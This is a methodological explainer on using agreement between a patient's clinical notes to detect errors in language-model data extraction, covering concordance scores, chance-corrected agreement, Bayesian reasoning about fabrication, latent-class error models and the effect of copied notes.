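# Agreement across a patient's notes as a check on language-model extraction

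## What the check compares and why it is used

An electronic health record has database columns for diagnosis codes, laboratory values, prescriptions and other items that staff choose from menus. It also has clinical notes, written in prose, that describe what the patient reported, what the clinician found and how the illness began. Researchers need columns to count or compare patients, so they have long paid people to read the notes and fill in tables by hand. A large language model, a program that produces text in reply to written instructions, can do this far faster. In extraction, the model reads a note and returns the value of a named field, such as "smoking status: former".

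A wrong value looks the same as a right one in the finished table, and checking for agreement across a patient's notes is one way to look for errors. Many patients have several notes, some from the same encounter (a single contact with a health service) and some from encounters years apart, and the same fact often appears in more than one. If the model reads each note separately and returns different values for that fact, either at least one value is wrong or the patient has changed. The check does not require knowing the true value, so it can run on fields that have no answer key.

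### Fields without an answer key

Researchers can score the model against a structured label, meaning a coded entry for the same fact, but often the database has none. *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (Schwethelm, Kuntzer and colleagues, 2026) converted 300,720 discharge summaries from MIMIC, a widely used public database of hospital records, into tables and compared each section with the tables MIMIC already had. The patient's condition at discharge, the discharge medications, the physical examination and the pertinent test findings had no structured counterpart. Past medical history had a partial one, but the notes yielded ten times as many rows as the diagnosis codes did.

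Structured fields have the same gap for smoking. They usually record whether someone smokes, but Palmer, Hassanpour and colleagues (2019), in *Building a tobacco user registry by extracting multiple smoking behaviors*, pointed out that they miss details such as the quit date and pack-years (packs smoked per day multiplied by years of smoking). Luo, Graber-Naidich and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging large language models to extract smoking history from clinical notes*, found no structured smoking status at the time of diagnosis for 2,913 of 7,060 lung cancer patients, though 1,899 of those had at least one note that mentioned smoking or tobacco. Other facts, such as how well a patient functions, are rarely entered in structured fields at all. A cancer researcher who worked with Sivaraman, Turnham and colleagues (2026), in *"I Know Where to Look," But Does the LLM?*, described teaching students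 to work this out from mentions of walking aids or a nursing home.

A structured label can also be wrong. *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms*, a 2026 radiation oncology study, rechecked routinely entered database values and found mismatches in about 7.5% of cases. Mahbub, Dams and colleagues (2026) note in *A Multi-Stage Validation Framework for Trustworthy Large-scale Clinical Information Extraction* that when a model finds a substance use disorder that is missing from the codes, the mismatch doesn't show whether the model or the codes are wrong.

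That leaves expert review, which is slow. Schwethelm and colleagues needed three doctors and 13,744 judgements to validate ten sections of one document type, and Mahbub and colleagues note that reviewers must repeat the work for each new task, model update or health system. The three doctors put accuracy between 92.2% and 99.8%, depending on the section, so any faster check has to find fairly rare errors.

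### Four causes of a conflict

When two notes about one patient yield different values, the possible cause that most worries people is fabrication, in which the model returns a value for a field the note doesn't mention. Sivaraman and colleagues saw a version of this when their software split long notes into chunks. The model returned answers about whether a patient had received further therapy after surgery even for chunks that held no evidence either way, until the team added an instruction to return nothing in such cases. The team reported seeing no hallucinations in any of its seven projects, so it evidently did not count these answers as hallucinations. *Data extraction methods for systematic review (semi)automation*, a running survey of extraction from research papers, lists missing information among the reported triggers for invented content. It describes models tuned on randomised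 trials that supplied the details one would expect of a trial when given other kinds of study. Such details are default answers, which are values a model tends to return when the text contains no relevant information.

In a misreading, the note contains the information, but the model extracts it incorrectly. Luo and colleagues traced errors to approximate dates, confusion between past and current smoking, and histories with several attempts to quit. Fabrication and misreading both produce spurious extractions, which are values the note does not support, but they have to be detected in different ways. *CliniCIRCA* (2026), a system that builds timelines of psychiatric patients from their records, scores the two faults separately. The first score measures whether an extracted event keeps the negations, uncertainties and quantities of the source. The second covers claims with no support anywhere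 in the note. Only human reviewers assign the second score, because a reviewer has to search the whole note to confirm that something is missing.

*Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction* (2026) classified the errors three older models made when extracting data from research papers. Missing or incorrect data made up 91.4% of errors, and fabricated data made up between 0.7% and 14.4%, depending on the model and the kind of data. The intervals around those shares are wide, and the study tested research papers rather than clinical notes. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a conflict between notes means the model fabricated something.

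Source errors are errors in the note itself, and a model that extracts the note accurately will reproduce them. Stanford Medicine's *Rethinking lung cancer screening to reduce disparities* describes patients who are recorded as current smokers at one visit and never smokers at another. Luo and colleagues found a single note that said the patient had quit smoking in 2019 and also that the patient currently smoked a pack a day. Changing the prompt cannot correct such records. Under *CONTEXT-PCa* (2026), the protocol for a study of AI in prostate imaging, reviewers will validate the model by classifying every discrepancy between it and the human annotators as source ambiguity, annotator error or extraction error. Changes to the pipeline can fix only extraction errors, and source ambiguity limits the accuracy any method could reach.

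The last cause is real change. People quit smoking and tumours spread, so two different values can both be right for the dates they were recorded. One of Sivaraman's collaborators wanted to see what the system would return for a patient who began at stage 2 and later reached stage 4. Diagnoses also become more specific as evidence comes in. *Automated epilepsy and seizure type phenotyping with pre-trained language models* (2026) tracked epilepsy classifications in more than 77,000 notes and found that patients in the vague categories, "unspecified focal" and "unclassified", were the most likely to change category.

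The check works best on a stable field, such as age at first seizure, whose true value should not differ between notes. It works less well on a field that changes, such as current medication. Smoking status is partly stable, since a current smoker can become a former smoker but a former smoker cannot become someone who never smoked. Luo and colleagues drew a graph of plausible and implausible transitions and treated only the implausible ones as conflicts. Changing fields need a rule like this instead of a plain test of whether two values match, and the rule requires reliable dates on the notes.

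Real change cannot explain a disagreement on a stable field, so three causes remain. The disagreement alone is not enough to tell them apart, and the probability that it reflects a fabrication depends on how often each cause occurs.

### The procedure, with an example

The check takes five steps.

1. Define the field and its allowed values, including one for "not documented". Murin (2026), in *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction to prompt, model, and schema*, used three values for yes-or-no facts: "yes" when the note affirms the fact, "no" when it explicitly denies it, and "not documented" when it is silent.
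2. Run the same model with the same instructions on each of the patient's notes, one at a time, and keep the date and type of the note beside each answer.
3. Set the abstentions aside. A note that does not mention smoking neither supports nor contradicts a note that does.
4. Put the remaining values into a common form and compare every pair. Luo and colleagues, when they scored their model against human labels, converted weekly and monthly cigarette counts to packs per day and accepted any value inside a stated range such as 10–15 years. A comparison between notes needs similar rules, or it will report differences of wording as differences of fact.
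5. Compute the share of pairs that match, which is the patient's concordance for that field, and flag the patient if it falls below a chosen threshold.

The third step depends on the model abstaining when a note does not mention the finding in question. If the model writes "no" instead, the comparison treats that answer as though a clinician had asked about the finding and ruled it out.

Consider a constructed case. A patient with epilepsy has five notes, and the field is age at first seizure. The model returns 14, 14, not documented, 31 and 14. Without the abstention there are four values, which make six pairs. The three 14s match one another in three pairs, and the 31 clashes with each of them in the other three, so concordance is 3/6, or 0.5. In general, if a patient has *n* values and the value *v* occurs *n*ᵥ times, then

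concordance = Σ *n*ᵥ(*n*ᵥ − 1) / *n*(*n* − 1),

which here gives (3 × 2 + 1 × 0) / (4 × 3) = 0.5.

The same four values can also be put to a vote, which 14 wins with three of four. Concordance shows whether the answers for a patient conflict and somebody should look at them, while the vote suggests which answer to keep and which to doubt. Concordance would still be 0.5 if 31 were the true age, which is possible. A specialist may have taken a fresh history and written 31, while three other clinicians copied 14 from an old referral letter. Or 31 may be the patient's age on the day of the visit, which the model mistook for the age at onset. A reviewer has to open the notes to find out.

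Existing systems tend to go straight to a single value for each patient. *PrecLLM* (Qu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) uses a small model to label each relevant passage in a patient's notes "Yes", "No" or "Unknown", then takes a majority vote over the "Yes" and "No" labels, with "Undecided" as a possible result. Luo and colleagues use a rule that can overturn a majority. When a patient's recorded smoking status changes from "former" to "never", their algorithm looks for an earlier quit date or pack-year figure. If it finds one, it changes "never" to "former". Otherwise, it changes the earlier "former" to "never". They reason that people are more likely to mistype a status than a specific number. With either method, a user who keeps only the final value can't see how much the notes conflicted.

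Concordance also depends on the number of notes. If one of *n* values differs and the others all match, concordance is (*n* − 2)/*n*, which is zero with two values, 0.5 with four, and 0.9 with twenty. A threshold of 0.8 would flag the patient with four values and pass the one with twenty, though each has one odd value. Anyone looking for individual bad values should therefore list the notes whose values differ as well as the score.

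### Why the model must read each note separately

Modern models can process a whole patient record at once, and for some purposes that is the better design. Pandi Selvaraj (2025), in *Patient records to timelines*, joined all of a cancer patient's documents, a median of 139, into one input and had the model write a single timeline. If the five seizure notes had been joined this way, the model would probably have returned one age, 14 or 31, and hidden the conflict. Asking for a separate answer for each note does not help much if the notes are still joined, because the first note would be part of the input when the model answered for the third. The model could then return 14 for the note that gives no age, and that fabricated answer would look like support for 14.

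The model must process each note in a separate run, with no other notes or earlier answers in the input. *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* (2025) does this for heart failure, extracting the relevant details from one note at a time and storing them under the note's type and date. A reviewer can then go straight to the note behind a value that differs from the others.

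A model that is given one note at a time will miss facts that can only be established from several documents. For example, Sivaraman's collaborators explained that the date of a cancer's return may come from a biopsy, a scan or a clinician's remark, and that a reader has to weigh these together. The check therefore suits fields that can be filled in from a single note.

Even when the model reads each note separately, the notes may not be independent. Clinicians copy text from old notes into new ones, and a record may contain the same document several times. *Configurable Clinical Information Extraction with Agentic RAG* (2026) reports that removing duplicated content cut a median of 33.5% of the documents per patient. If all three 14s in the example come from copies of one letter, the vote is one against one. Exact duplicates are easy to remove before the comparison, but passages copied and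 then edited are harder to catch.

### Measuring agreement

The share of matching pairs is called raw agreement, and for one patient it is the concordance. There are two ways to combine patients across a cohort, and their results can differ a good deal. Averaging the patients' scores gives each patient equal weight. Pooling all the pairs gives most of the weight to patients with many values, because a patient with 500 values contributes 124,750 pairs while a patient with two contributes one. Sivaraman's projects had between 1 and 500 notes per patient, so the choice matters in practice.

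Raw agreement leaves out the notes that yielded no value. Coverage measures the share of notes that did yield one, which in the seizure example is four of five, or 0.8. Low coverage may reflect the records themselves. Schwethelm and colleagues, who count coverage by admission, found a non-empty section on major procedures in only 53.1% of admissions and attributed this to what the source notes contained. Low coverage may also mean that the model misses values, which concordance cannot detect because a missed value is treated as an abstention and dropped from the comparison. Very high coverage can be suspicious too. If every note from an eye clinic yields an age at first seizure, some of those ages are probably made up. Concordance cannot be calculated for patients with fewer than two values, and a study should report how many there are.

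Exact matching is a crude test for numbers because it ignores how far apart they are. If the 31 in the example (14, 14, 31, 14) were 15, concordance would still be 0.5, although a one-year error matters much less. The intraclass correlation (ICC) takes the size of differences into account. It is the variance between patients divided by the total variance (between and within patients), so it approaches 1 when each patient's values lie close together compared with the spread across the cohort. Changing the 31 to 15 reduces the variance within that patient's values from 72.25 to 0.25. However, the ICC can be high despite real errors if the cohort's values are widely spread. In *Abnormal Head Movements in Neurological Conditions* (2026), language models extracted the sample sizes of published studies, and the ICC between models was 1.000. Yet the models gave exactly the same number for only 94.5%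 of papers, and differed by more than one patient for about 5%. A study of numeric fields should report both the ICC and the exact match rate.

All of these measures need a baseline, because notes can agree on a field simply because most patients have the same answer. In a hypothetical example, the answer for "previous epilepsy surgery" is "no" for 95% of patients, and two notes from the same patient agree 92% of the time. For two notes from different patients, the probability is 0.95 × 0.95 that both answers are "no" and 0.05 × 0.05 that both are "yes", so they agree 90.5% of the time, only 1.5 percentage points less. For age at first seizure, notes from different patients might agree 3% of the time, so 92% agreement between notes from the same patient would show that the answers depend very strongly on the patient.

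This different-patient baseline also helps detect a model that gives the same answer regardless of what a note contains. A model that returned "no" for every note would score perfect concordance, but notes from different patients would agree perfectly too, so the gap between the two figures would be zero. The comparison is fairest when the paired notes come from the same kind of clinic and the same period, since otherwise some of the gap may reflect differences between departments rather than between patients.

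Cohen's kappa builds a similar correction into one number. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* gives the formula as

κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ),

where *P*ₒ is the observed agreement and *P*ₑ the agreement expected by chance. With the baseline standing in for *P*ₑ, the surgery field scores (0.92 − 0.905) / 0.095, or about 0.16, and the seizure field about 0.92. Strictly, Cohen's kappa compares two raters who each judge every case. It fits a comparison of, say, admission notes with discharge summaries, while a varying pile of notes needs one of the versions for several raters, such as Fleiss' kappa.

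Statisticians have long complained that kappa can be low when raw agreement is high. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* finds that this starts to happen once one value accounts for more than about 60% of cases, and that an alternative, Gwet's AC1, is much less affected. Schwethelm and colleagues reported AC1 for their doctors because most extractions were correct, which inflates raw agreement. The complaint is fair if the purpose is to learn how consistently two doctors apply a rule. For notes of one patient, a low kappa is useful because it indicates that agreement on that field hardly distinguishes a model that reads the notes from one that guesses the usual answer. Kappa does become erratic when a value is very rare, and Murin drops any field with fewer than ten positive answers in the sample.

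However, even flawless extraction can produce a small gap over the baseline. If 99% of patients never had surgery, a flawless model's answers would agree across every patient's notes but beat the baseline by only two points. The check can barely distinguish good extraction from bad on such a field, so the field needs expert labels, with extra sampling of the rare "yes" answers.

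## What probability theory says agreement can show

When two notes disagree on a stable field, the model may have made something up, but a misreading or an error in the source could produce the same conflict. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, gives the probability of fabrication from three inputs: how common fabrications are, how often two fabrications disagree, and how often two values disagree when the notes do document the field.

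### When a disagreement points to fabrication

Suppose that neither of two notes mentions a field and the model fills it in for both. Write *p*ᵥ for the probability that it invents the value *v*. If the two inventions are independent, both are *v* with probability *p*ᵥ², and the probability that they match on some value or other is

Σ *p*ᵥ².

The sum is small if the model's invented answers are spread over many values, and close to 1 if the model nearly always returns the same default answer.

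Two constructed cases show how much this matters. In both, 20% of pairs are fabricated, meaning that neither note documents the field but the model gives a value for each anyway. In the other 80%, both notes document the field and each extracted value has a 95% chance of being right. The 20% is illustrative, not a measured rate.

In the first case the field is age at first seizure, recorded in 20 five-year bands, and the model's inventions spread evenly over the bands. Two fabrications agree with probability 20 × 0.05², or 5%. Two supported values agree when both are right, which has probability 0.95² = 0.9025, and very occasionally when both are wrong in the same way, so they disagree about 9.7% of the time. The probability that a disagreeing pair is fabricated is therefore

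(0.20 × 0.95) / (0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.097) ≈ 0.71.

In the second case the field is "previous epilepsy surgery", and a model with no evidence in the notes answers "no" 90% of the time. Two fabrications now agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. Supported values disagree 9.5% of the time, about as often as before, but a disagreeing pair is fabricated with probability only 0.036 / (0.036 + 0.076), or about 0.32.

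| | Age at first seizure, 20 bands | Previous surgery, yes or no |
|---|---|---|
| Two fabrications agree | 5% | 82% |
| Two supported values agree | 90.3% | 90.5% |
| Pairs that disagree, out of all pairs | 26.8% | 11.2% |
| Fabricated pairs that disagree | 95% | 18% |
| Probability of fabrication after a disagreement | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| Probability of fabrication after an agreement | 0.014 | 0.18 |

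Agreement is reassuring for the seizure field, where it reduces the probability of fabrication from 0.20 to 0.014. For the surgery field, the probability falls only to 0.18, which barely justifies comparing the notes. The model's accuracy on documented facts is the same in both columns, so the difference comes entirely from how it guesses.

The starting rate of fabrication also matters. If only 2% of pairs are fabricated, a disagreement on the seizure field raises the probability of fabrication to about 0.17, so roughly five in six flagged pairs will be misreadings or source errors. The flagged pairs are still worth reviewing, but a team that reports its disagreement rate as its fabrication rate will be badly wrong.

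Neither case covers pairs in which one note documents the field and the other doesn't mention it. In these pairs, an invented seizure band matches the documented one 5% of the time, as before. For the surgery field, the pair disagrees 86% of the time if the patient had surgery, but only 14% of the time if not, because the documented "no" and the default "no" usually match. One note that documents the field is therefore enough to reveal a default answer in most patients for whom the default is wrong, and these patients matter most for counting operations.

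### Guesses that follow the patient

The different-patient baseline can expose a model that gives every patient the same default answer, but not one that guesses from the patient's characteristics. A patient's notes usually give age, sex and main diagnosis even when they omit smoking history, so a model that guesses smoking status from those cues will tend to make the same guess from each note.

In a constructed cohort, no note mentions smoking. Half the patients have chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lung disease that smoking often causes, and all their notes list the diagnosis. For each of these notes, the model independently outputs "former smoker" with probability 0.90 and "never smoker" otherwise. For the other half of the patients, the probabilities are reversed. Two notes from the same patient therefore agree with probability 0.82. Across the cohort, the model gives each answer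 half the time, so two notes from different patients agree with probability 0.50. The gap is 32 percentage points and kappa is 0.64. Many readers would take this as evidence of decent extraction, even though the notes contain no smoking status to extract.

Let *p*ᵢᵥ be the probability that the model invents value *v* for patient *i*. Agreement within patients is the average over patients of Σ *p*ᵢᵥ², while agreement between patients is the sum of the squares of the average probabilities. The difference is the variance of *p*ᵢᵥ across patients, summed over values. It is zero only if the model guesses in the same way for every patient, so any cue that appears throughout a patient's notes and influences the guess will produce a positive difference.

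An analyst can shrink this false signal by taking the baseline from different patients who share the suspected cue. Within the lung disease group, different patients' invented answers also agree 82% of the time, so the gap disappears. However, true answers also vary less among patients with the same age and diagnosis, so this baseline narrows the gap for good extraction too. The correction works only for cues the analyst has thought of.

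### Accuracy from agreement alone

Under strong assumptions, agreement can also yield an estimate of accuracy without any labels. Platanios, Blum and Mitchell, in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, start from the fact that two sources of yes-or-no answers agree when both are right or both are wrong. If *e*₁ and *e*₂ are their error rates and *e*₁₂ is the rate at which they are wrong together, the agreement rate is

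*A* = 1 − *e*₁ − *e*₂ + 2*e*₁₂.

This is always true, but it has three unknowns and only one quantity that anyone can observe without labels. Each assumption removes an unknown. Independent errors allow *e*₁*e*₂ to replace *e*₁₂, and equal error rates leave a single unknown, the shared accuracy *p*. The equation becomes *A* = *p*² + (1 − *p*)², and solving it gives

*p* = (1 + √(2*A* − 1)) / 2.

If two equally accurate kinds of note make independent errors about a yes-or-no fact and agree 82% of the time, their accuracy is either 90% or 10%. Both are possible because two sources that are each wrong 90% of the time agree as often as two that are each right 90% of the time. Only the assumption that accuracy is above 50% rules out the lower figure.

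The calculation also assumes that errors are symmetric, meaning equally common whether the true answer is yes or no. The fabricated pairs in the surgery example also agreed 82% of the time, which gives an accuracy of 0.90 under the formula. If half the patients had in fact had surgery, only half of those answers would be right. The formula fails here, even though the guesses do not influence one another, because the model is wrong for 10% of the patients whose answer is "no" and 90% of those whose answer is "yes". This difference cannot be detected from the agreement rate.

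With more than two possible values, the equation changes because two wrong answers need not match. If errors are spread evenly over a 20-value field, 82% agreement implies an accuracy of about 0.905, close to the square root of 0.82. The equation's other solution is negative, so it can be ruled out. Even spreading is a strong assumption for notes, because a model that mistakes the patient's current age for the age at onset will repeat nearly the same wrong number in notes written close together.

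A third source removes the need for equal error rates. Write *u* = 1 − 2*e* for each source, which is 1 for a perfect source and 0 for one that does no better than a coin toss. Under independence, 2*A* − 1 for any two sources is the product of their two *u*s. Three sources give three such products, and

*u*₁² = (2*A*₁₂ − 1)(2*A*₁₃ − 1) / (2*A*₂₃ − 1).

Suppose that admission notes and discharge summaries agree 86% of the time, admission notes and clinic letters 77%, and discharge summaries and clinic letters 74%. Doubling each agreement rate and subtracting 1 gives 0.72, 0.54 and 0.48. For the admission notes, *u*² = 0.72 × 0.54 / 0.48 = 0.81, so *u* is 0.9. Since *u* is twice the accuracy minus 1, the accuracy is 0.95. The same steps give 0.90 for the discharge summaries and 0.80 for the letters. This calculation still assumes that the sources make independent errors, are more accurate than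 chance, and are equally accurate on patients whose true answer is "yes" and those whose true answer is "no". If every source is less accurate on the "yes" patients, the sources tend to fail on the same patients, so their errors are not independent overall.

Platanios and colleagues tested their methods on two real data sets and reported estimates within a few percentage points of the true accuracies. In one of their examples, a system sorts noun phrases into categories such as cities and foods, with one classifier using the spelling of the phrase and another using the surrounding words. Because those classifiers use different kinds of evidence, running one language model over several notes by clinicians who have read one another's notes is a much less favourable setting.

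### Models with a hidden true value

Epidemiologists faced the same problem with diagnostic tests and solved it with latent-class models. Such a model treats the patient's true value as an unobserved variable and gives each source separate error rates for patients whose true answer is "yes" and those whose true answer is "no". It assumes conditional independence, meaning that among patients with the same true value, an error by one source does not make an error by another more or less likely.

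Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, compare the number of unknowns with the number of observable proportions. With two sources, there are five unknowns, the four error rates and the prevalence (the share of patients whose true answer is "yes"), but the possible pairs of answers give only three independent proportions. Three sources have seven unknowns and seven proportions, so three is the minimum without further constraints, however many values the field has. A patient's notes don't need to fall into named types. If the notes are interchangeable and share two error rates, the proportions of patients with zero, one, two or three "yes" answers across three notes are just enough to estimate the prevalence and both rates.

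Dawid and Skene (1979) introduced the standard method in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, with patient records in mind. Walter and Irwig describe their data as coming from five anaesthetists who rated patients' fitness for surgery on a four-point scale. The method gives each rater a confusion matrix, a table of how often the rater gives each answer for each true value, and then alternates between two steps. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* sets out these steps for language models, and they also apply to notes.

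1. Using the current confusion matrices, compute the probability of each possible true value for each patient. In the notation of *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), this is proportional to the value's prevalence multiplied by the probability that each source would give the answer it gave if that value were true.
2. Using those probabilities as weights, recount the prevalence and the confusion matrices. Return to the first step until the numbers stop changing.

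For example, suppose that 10% of patients have had surgery, and that the model returns "yes" for 5% of notes from patients who have not had surgery and "no" for 20% of notes from patients who have. Two notes yield "yes" and one yields "no". The weight for "yes" is 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.0128, and the weight for "no" is 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0021, so the probability of surgery is 0.86. A majority vote would also choose "yes", but it would not show the 14% chance of error. Patients rarely have one note of every type, but the method can be extended to incomplete ratings, which the user's guide for Stan, a statistical modelling language, describes as relatively straightforward.

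The estimates can be very imprecise. Walter and Irwig fitted the model to three radiologists who looked for pleural thickening, a scarring of the lung's lining, in the X-rays of 1,692 asbestos workers. The estimated prevalence was 5.4%, so there were only about 90 true cases from which to estimate each reader's miss rate. The estimated miss rates were 24%, 36% and 25%, with standard errors of 11 to 17 percentage points. Treating the majority opinion as the truth gave much lower rates of 15%, 25% and 16%. Walter and Irwig note that correlated errors between two of the readers could also explain the results. They could not test that possibility because the model already had seven unknowns to estimate from seven proportions. Four or more sources allow a test, though it may have little power.

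Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed that two sources are enough to estimate error rates if there are two populations with different prevalences and each source has the same error rates in both. There are then six unknowns and six proportions from which to estimate them. They used results from two tuberculosis skin tests in a school district and a sanatorium, and estimated prevalences of 2.7% and 71.7%. The tests' estimated miss rates were 3.4% and 3.1%. In the study that supplied the sanatorium data, the tests missed 3.0% and 3.3% of 362 patients whose tuberculosis had been confirmed by culture. These figures are close to the estimates, but the comparison is not independent because both use data from that study. As with the simpler formula, there is also a mirror-image solution that swaps the sick and the healthy, and ruling it out requires prior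 knowledge that the tests are useful.

For notes, the two populations might be an epilepsy surgery clinic and a general neurology clinic. The assumption of equal error rates is then doubtful. Surgical notes nearly always mention past operations, so the model seldom has to guess. General notes often omit them, and if the model fabricates a default "no", it would miss many more true cases there. The assumption of conditional independence is also doubtful. Hui and Walter thought it reasonable for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test, but two notes in one record are seldom so unrelated.

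Some applications use fewer sources than the theory requires and compensate with labels. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applied the Dawid-Skene method to two language models, starting it from 400 human annotations and building in an expectation that the models are usually right. The method needs this outside information because agreement between two sources is not enough to estimate how accurate each one is.

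### What shared errors do to the estimates

Conditional independence fails when notes contain copied text, or when the model misreads a common phrase the same way each time or guesses from the same cues. Suppose the two notes that yielded "yes" in the surgery example are copies of one document. They then count as one piece of evidence, the weights become 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.016 for "yes" and 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.043 for "no", and the probability of surgery falls from 0.86 to 0.27. The best answer changes from "yes" to "no", although the error rates are the same.

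*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) constructs a similar reversal with three language models, two of which share training data and prompts. A method that assumes independence picks the wrong label even when given the correct error rates for each model. *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026) makes the same criticism of the Dawid-Skene family in general, because language models share training data and design.

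Dependence also distorts the estimated accuracies. In the earlier example, the admission notes, discharge summaries and clinic letters have true accuracies of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.80. If the summaries and letters were independent, both would be wrong for 2% of patients. If copying raises this to 6%, they agree 82% of the time instead of 74%. The three-source formula then gives 0.89 for the admission notes, 0.96 for the summaries and 0.85 for the letters. The admission notes are the most accurate source, but they now look worse than the summaries because they do not share the mistakes common to the summaries and letters. Walter and Irwig warn that positively correlated errors make error rates look too low, and that an observer who differs from the others may wrongly seem less skilful.

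A common way to express the loss is the effective number of sources. The average of *n* independent measurements has a variance *n* times smaller than that of a single measurement. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the average is only as precise as one taken from

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent measurements. Ten notes with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 10 / 5.5, or about 1.8. The number can never exceed 1/ρ, so at that correlation a patient with a thousand notes still has fewer than two effective ones.

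Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine language models from seven families. Each model decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, for 1,000 pairs of sentences, and Kohli scored the answers against the majority label from 100 human annotators. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. Their unanimous answers were right 90.9% of the time, compared with a predicted 99.99%. The Dawid-Skene method and accuracy weighting recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlation. The annotators disagreed on many of the pairs, so some of the models' errors may be defensible readings, but Kohli found that shared difficulty explained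 only a small part of the shortfall.

The effective number can overstate how far to trust a unanimous set of notes. Suppose that each of ten notes yields the right yes-or-no answer 90% of the time. For half the patients, all ten notes are copies of one document, and for the other half the errors are independent, so the average correlation between errors is 0.5. All ten answers are then wrong for about 5% of patients and right for about 62%, so a unanimous answer is wrong 7.4% of the time. Ten unanimous notes are therefore only slightly more reliable than one note, which is wrong 10% of the time, even though their effective number is 1.8. Two independent notes that agree would be wrong only 1.2% of the time. The agreement rate is also not enough to calculate ρ, because measuring the correlation between errors requires knowing which answers are wrong.

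If errors may depend on one another in any way, agreement gives no information about how common the true value is. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) prove this for yes-or-no answers in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*. Any pattern of answers could have come from a model whose answers follow the same distribution for true "yes" and true "no" patients, and the prevalence of true "yes" patients could then be anything from 0 to 100%. Assuming only that true "yes" cases produce at least as many "yes" answers as true "no" cases does not help, because a completely uninformative model also meets that condition.

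Some outside knowledge of the error rates restores an answer, at least as a range. Let *w* be the share of patients for whom most notes yield "yes". If this happens for at least a fraction *a* of patients whose true answer is "yes", and fails to happen for at least a fraction *b* of those whose true answer is "no", then the prevalence lies between

(*w* + *b* − 1) / *b* and *w* / *a*.

With *w* at 30%, *a* at 0.90 and *b* at 0.95, it lies between 26% and 33%. The calculation doesn't assume independence, but it needs values for *a* and *b*, which in practice come from expert labels on a sample. Chen and colleagues also advise against reducing the answers to a count. In their example, where three models labelled toxic text, recording which model gave which answer roughly halved the width of the range. The equivalent for notes is to record the note type beside each value, since two clinic letters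 disagreeing with two admission notes is different evidence from a two-two tie with no note types recorded.

Researchers can also try to make independence more plausible. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) suggests using models from different families, varying the prompts at random, and accounting for recorded information that might explain shared errors. For notes, that information could include the patient's age and diagnosis. The paper's method also sorts measurements into at least three groups and requires independence only between groups, so all the notes that derive from one referral letter could form a single group. Using a different model family would help with errors that arise because models guess in similar ways, but not with copied text, because both models would be given the same wrong sentence.

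### Precedents from web extraction

Every model so far counts any departure from the patient's true value as an error, whether the language model misread the note or the note itself was wrong. Researchers who extracted facts from web pages faced this problem on a far larger scale. They had the same reason to look at agreement, since the web repeats many facts and nobody could label them all.

Downey, Etzioni and Soderland (2005), in *A Probabilistic Model of Redundancy in Information Extraction*, modelled each extraction as a draw from an urn of labelled balls to work out how much repetition should raise confidence in an extracted fact. Correct labels tend to be on more balls than wrong ones, so a label drawn repeatedly is probably correct, but the number of draws matters as much as the number of appearances. In a constructed example, each correct label is on 1% of the balls, each wrong label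 is on 0.1%, and there are equally many labels of each kind. If a label appears five times in 500 draws, the odds are about 1,100 to 1 that it is correct. If it appears five times in 2,000 draws, the odds are about 700 to 1 that it is wrong, because a correct label would be expected to appear about 20 times.

The same reasoning applies to a patient's record. If three notes give 14 as the age at first seizure, that is good evidence when only four notes give an age, but poor evidence when sixty do. The analogy is weaker beyond this point because the urn model assumes independent draws, while a patient's record is a small set of notes by people who read one another's notes.

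Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2015), in *Knowledge-Based Trust*, separated extraction errors from source errors. Their data were 2.8 billion facts that 16 systems at Google had extracted from more than two billion web pages. Earlier work had shown that extraction errors were far more common than false statements on the pages. Their model has two hidden layers, one for whether a page states a value and one for whether the value is true.

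The worked example is Barack Obama's nationality. Four pages list it as American, two list it as Kenyan, and two don't mention it. Five extractors of varying quality read the eight pages and produce 12 votes for the USA and 12 for Kenya, so a simple count is tied. The model breaks the tie in two stages.

The method first estimates what each page states. It weights each extractor's answer according to the extractor's probability of finding a value that is on the page and its probability of returning one that is not. Returning nothing also counts as evidence. On one page that does not mention nationality, two extractors returned "Kenya" but the most reliable extractor returned nothing, and the probability that the page states "Kenya" is only about 0.07. The second stage combines what the pages state to estimate which value is true. If four pages state "USA" and two state "Kenya", each with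 an assumed accuracy of 0.6, the probability is 0.995 for the USA and 0.004 for Kenya.

The web page that doesn't state a value corresponds to a clinical note that doesn't state one. The basic concordance check compares one model's answers across notes and ignores its abstentions. Dong and colleagues compare several extractors on the same page, so one extractor's abstention is evidence against another's answer. A single model that reads each note once provides no such comparison. If it returns 31 from one note and 14 from three others, its answers don't show whether the first note states 31 or the model misread it. A second extractor reading the same four notes could help distinguish these cases, provided that it doesn't make the same mistakes.

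On the web data, the two-layer model had a squared error of 0.105, compared with 0.131 for a one-layer model that treated each combination of extractor and page as a source. Even with billions of extractions to compare, starting from a partial set of known facts, taken from the public database Freebase, reduced the error more than switching to the two-layer model did. It cut the one-layer model's error to 0.063 and the two-layer model's to 0.054.

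Some websites copy data from others, and Dong and colleagues left detecting these copies at web scale to future work. A hospital record is small enough to search for copies, but edited ones are still hard to detect.

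## Studies of whether a patient's notes agree with one another

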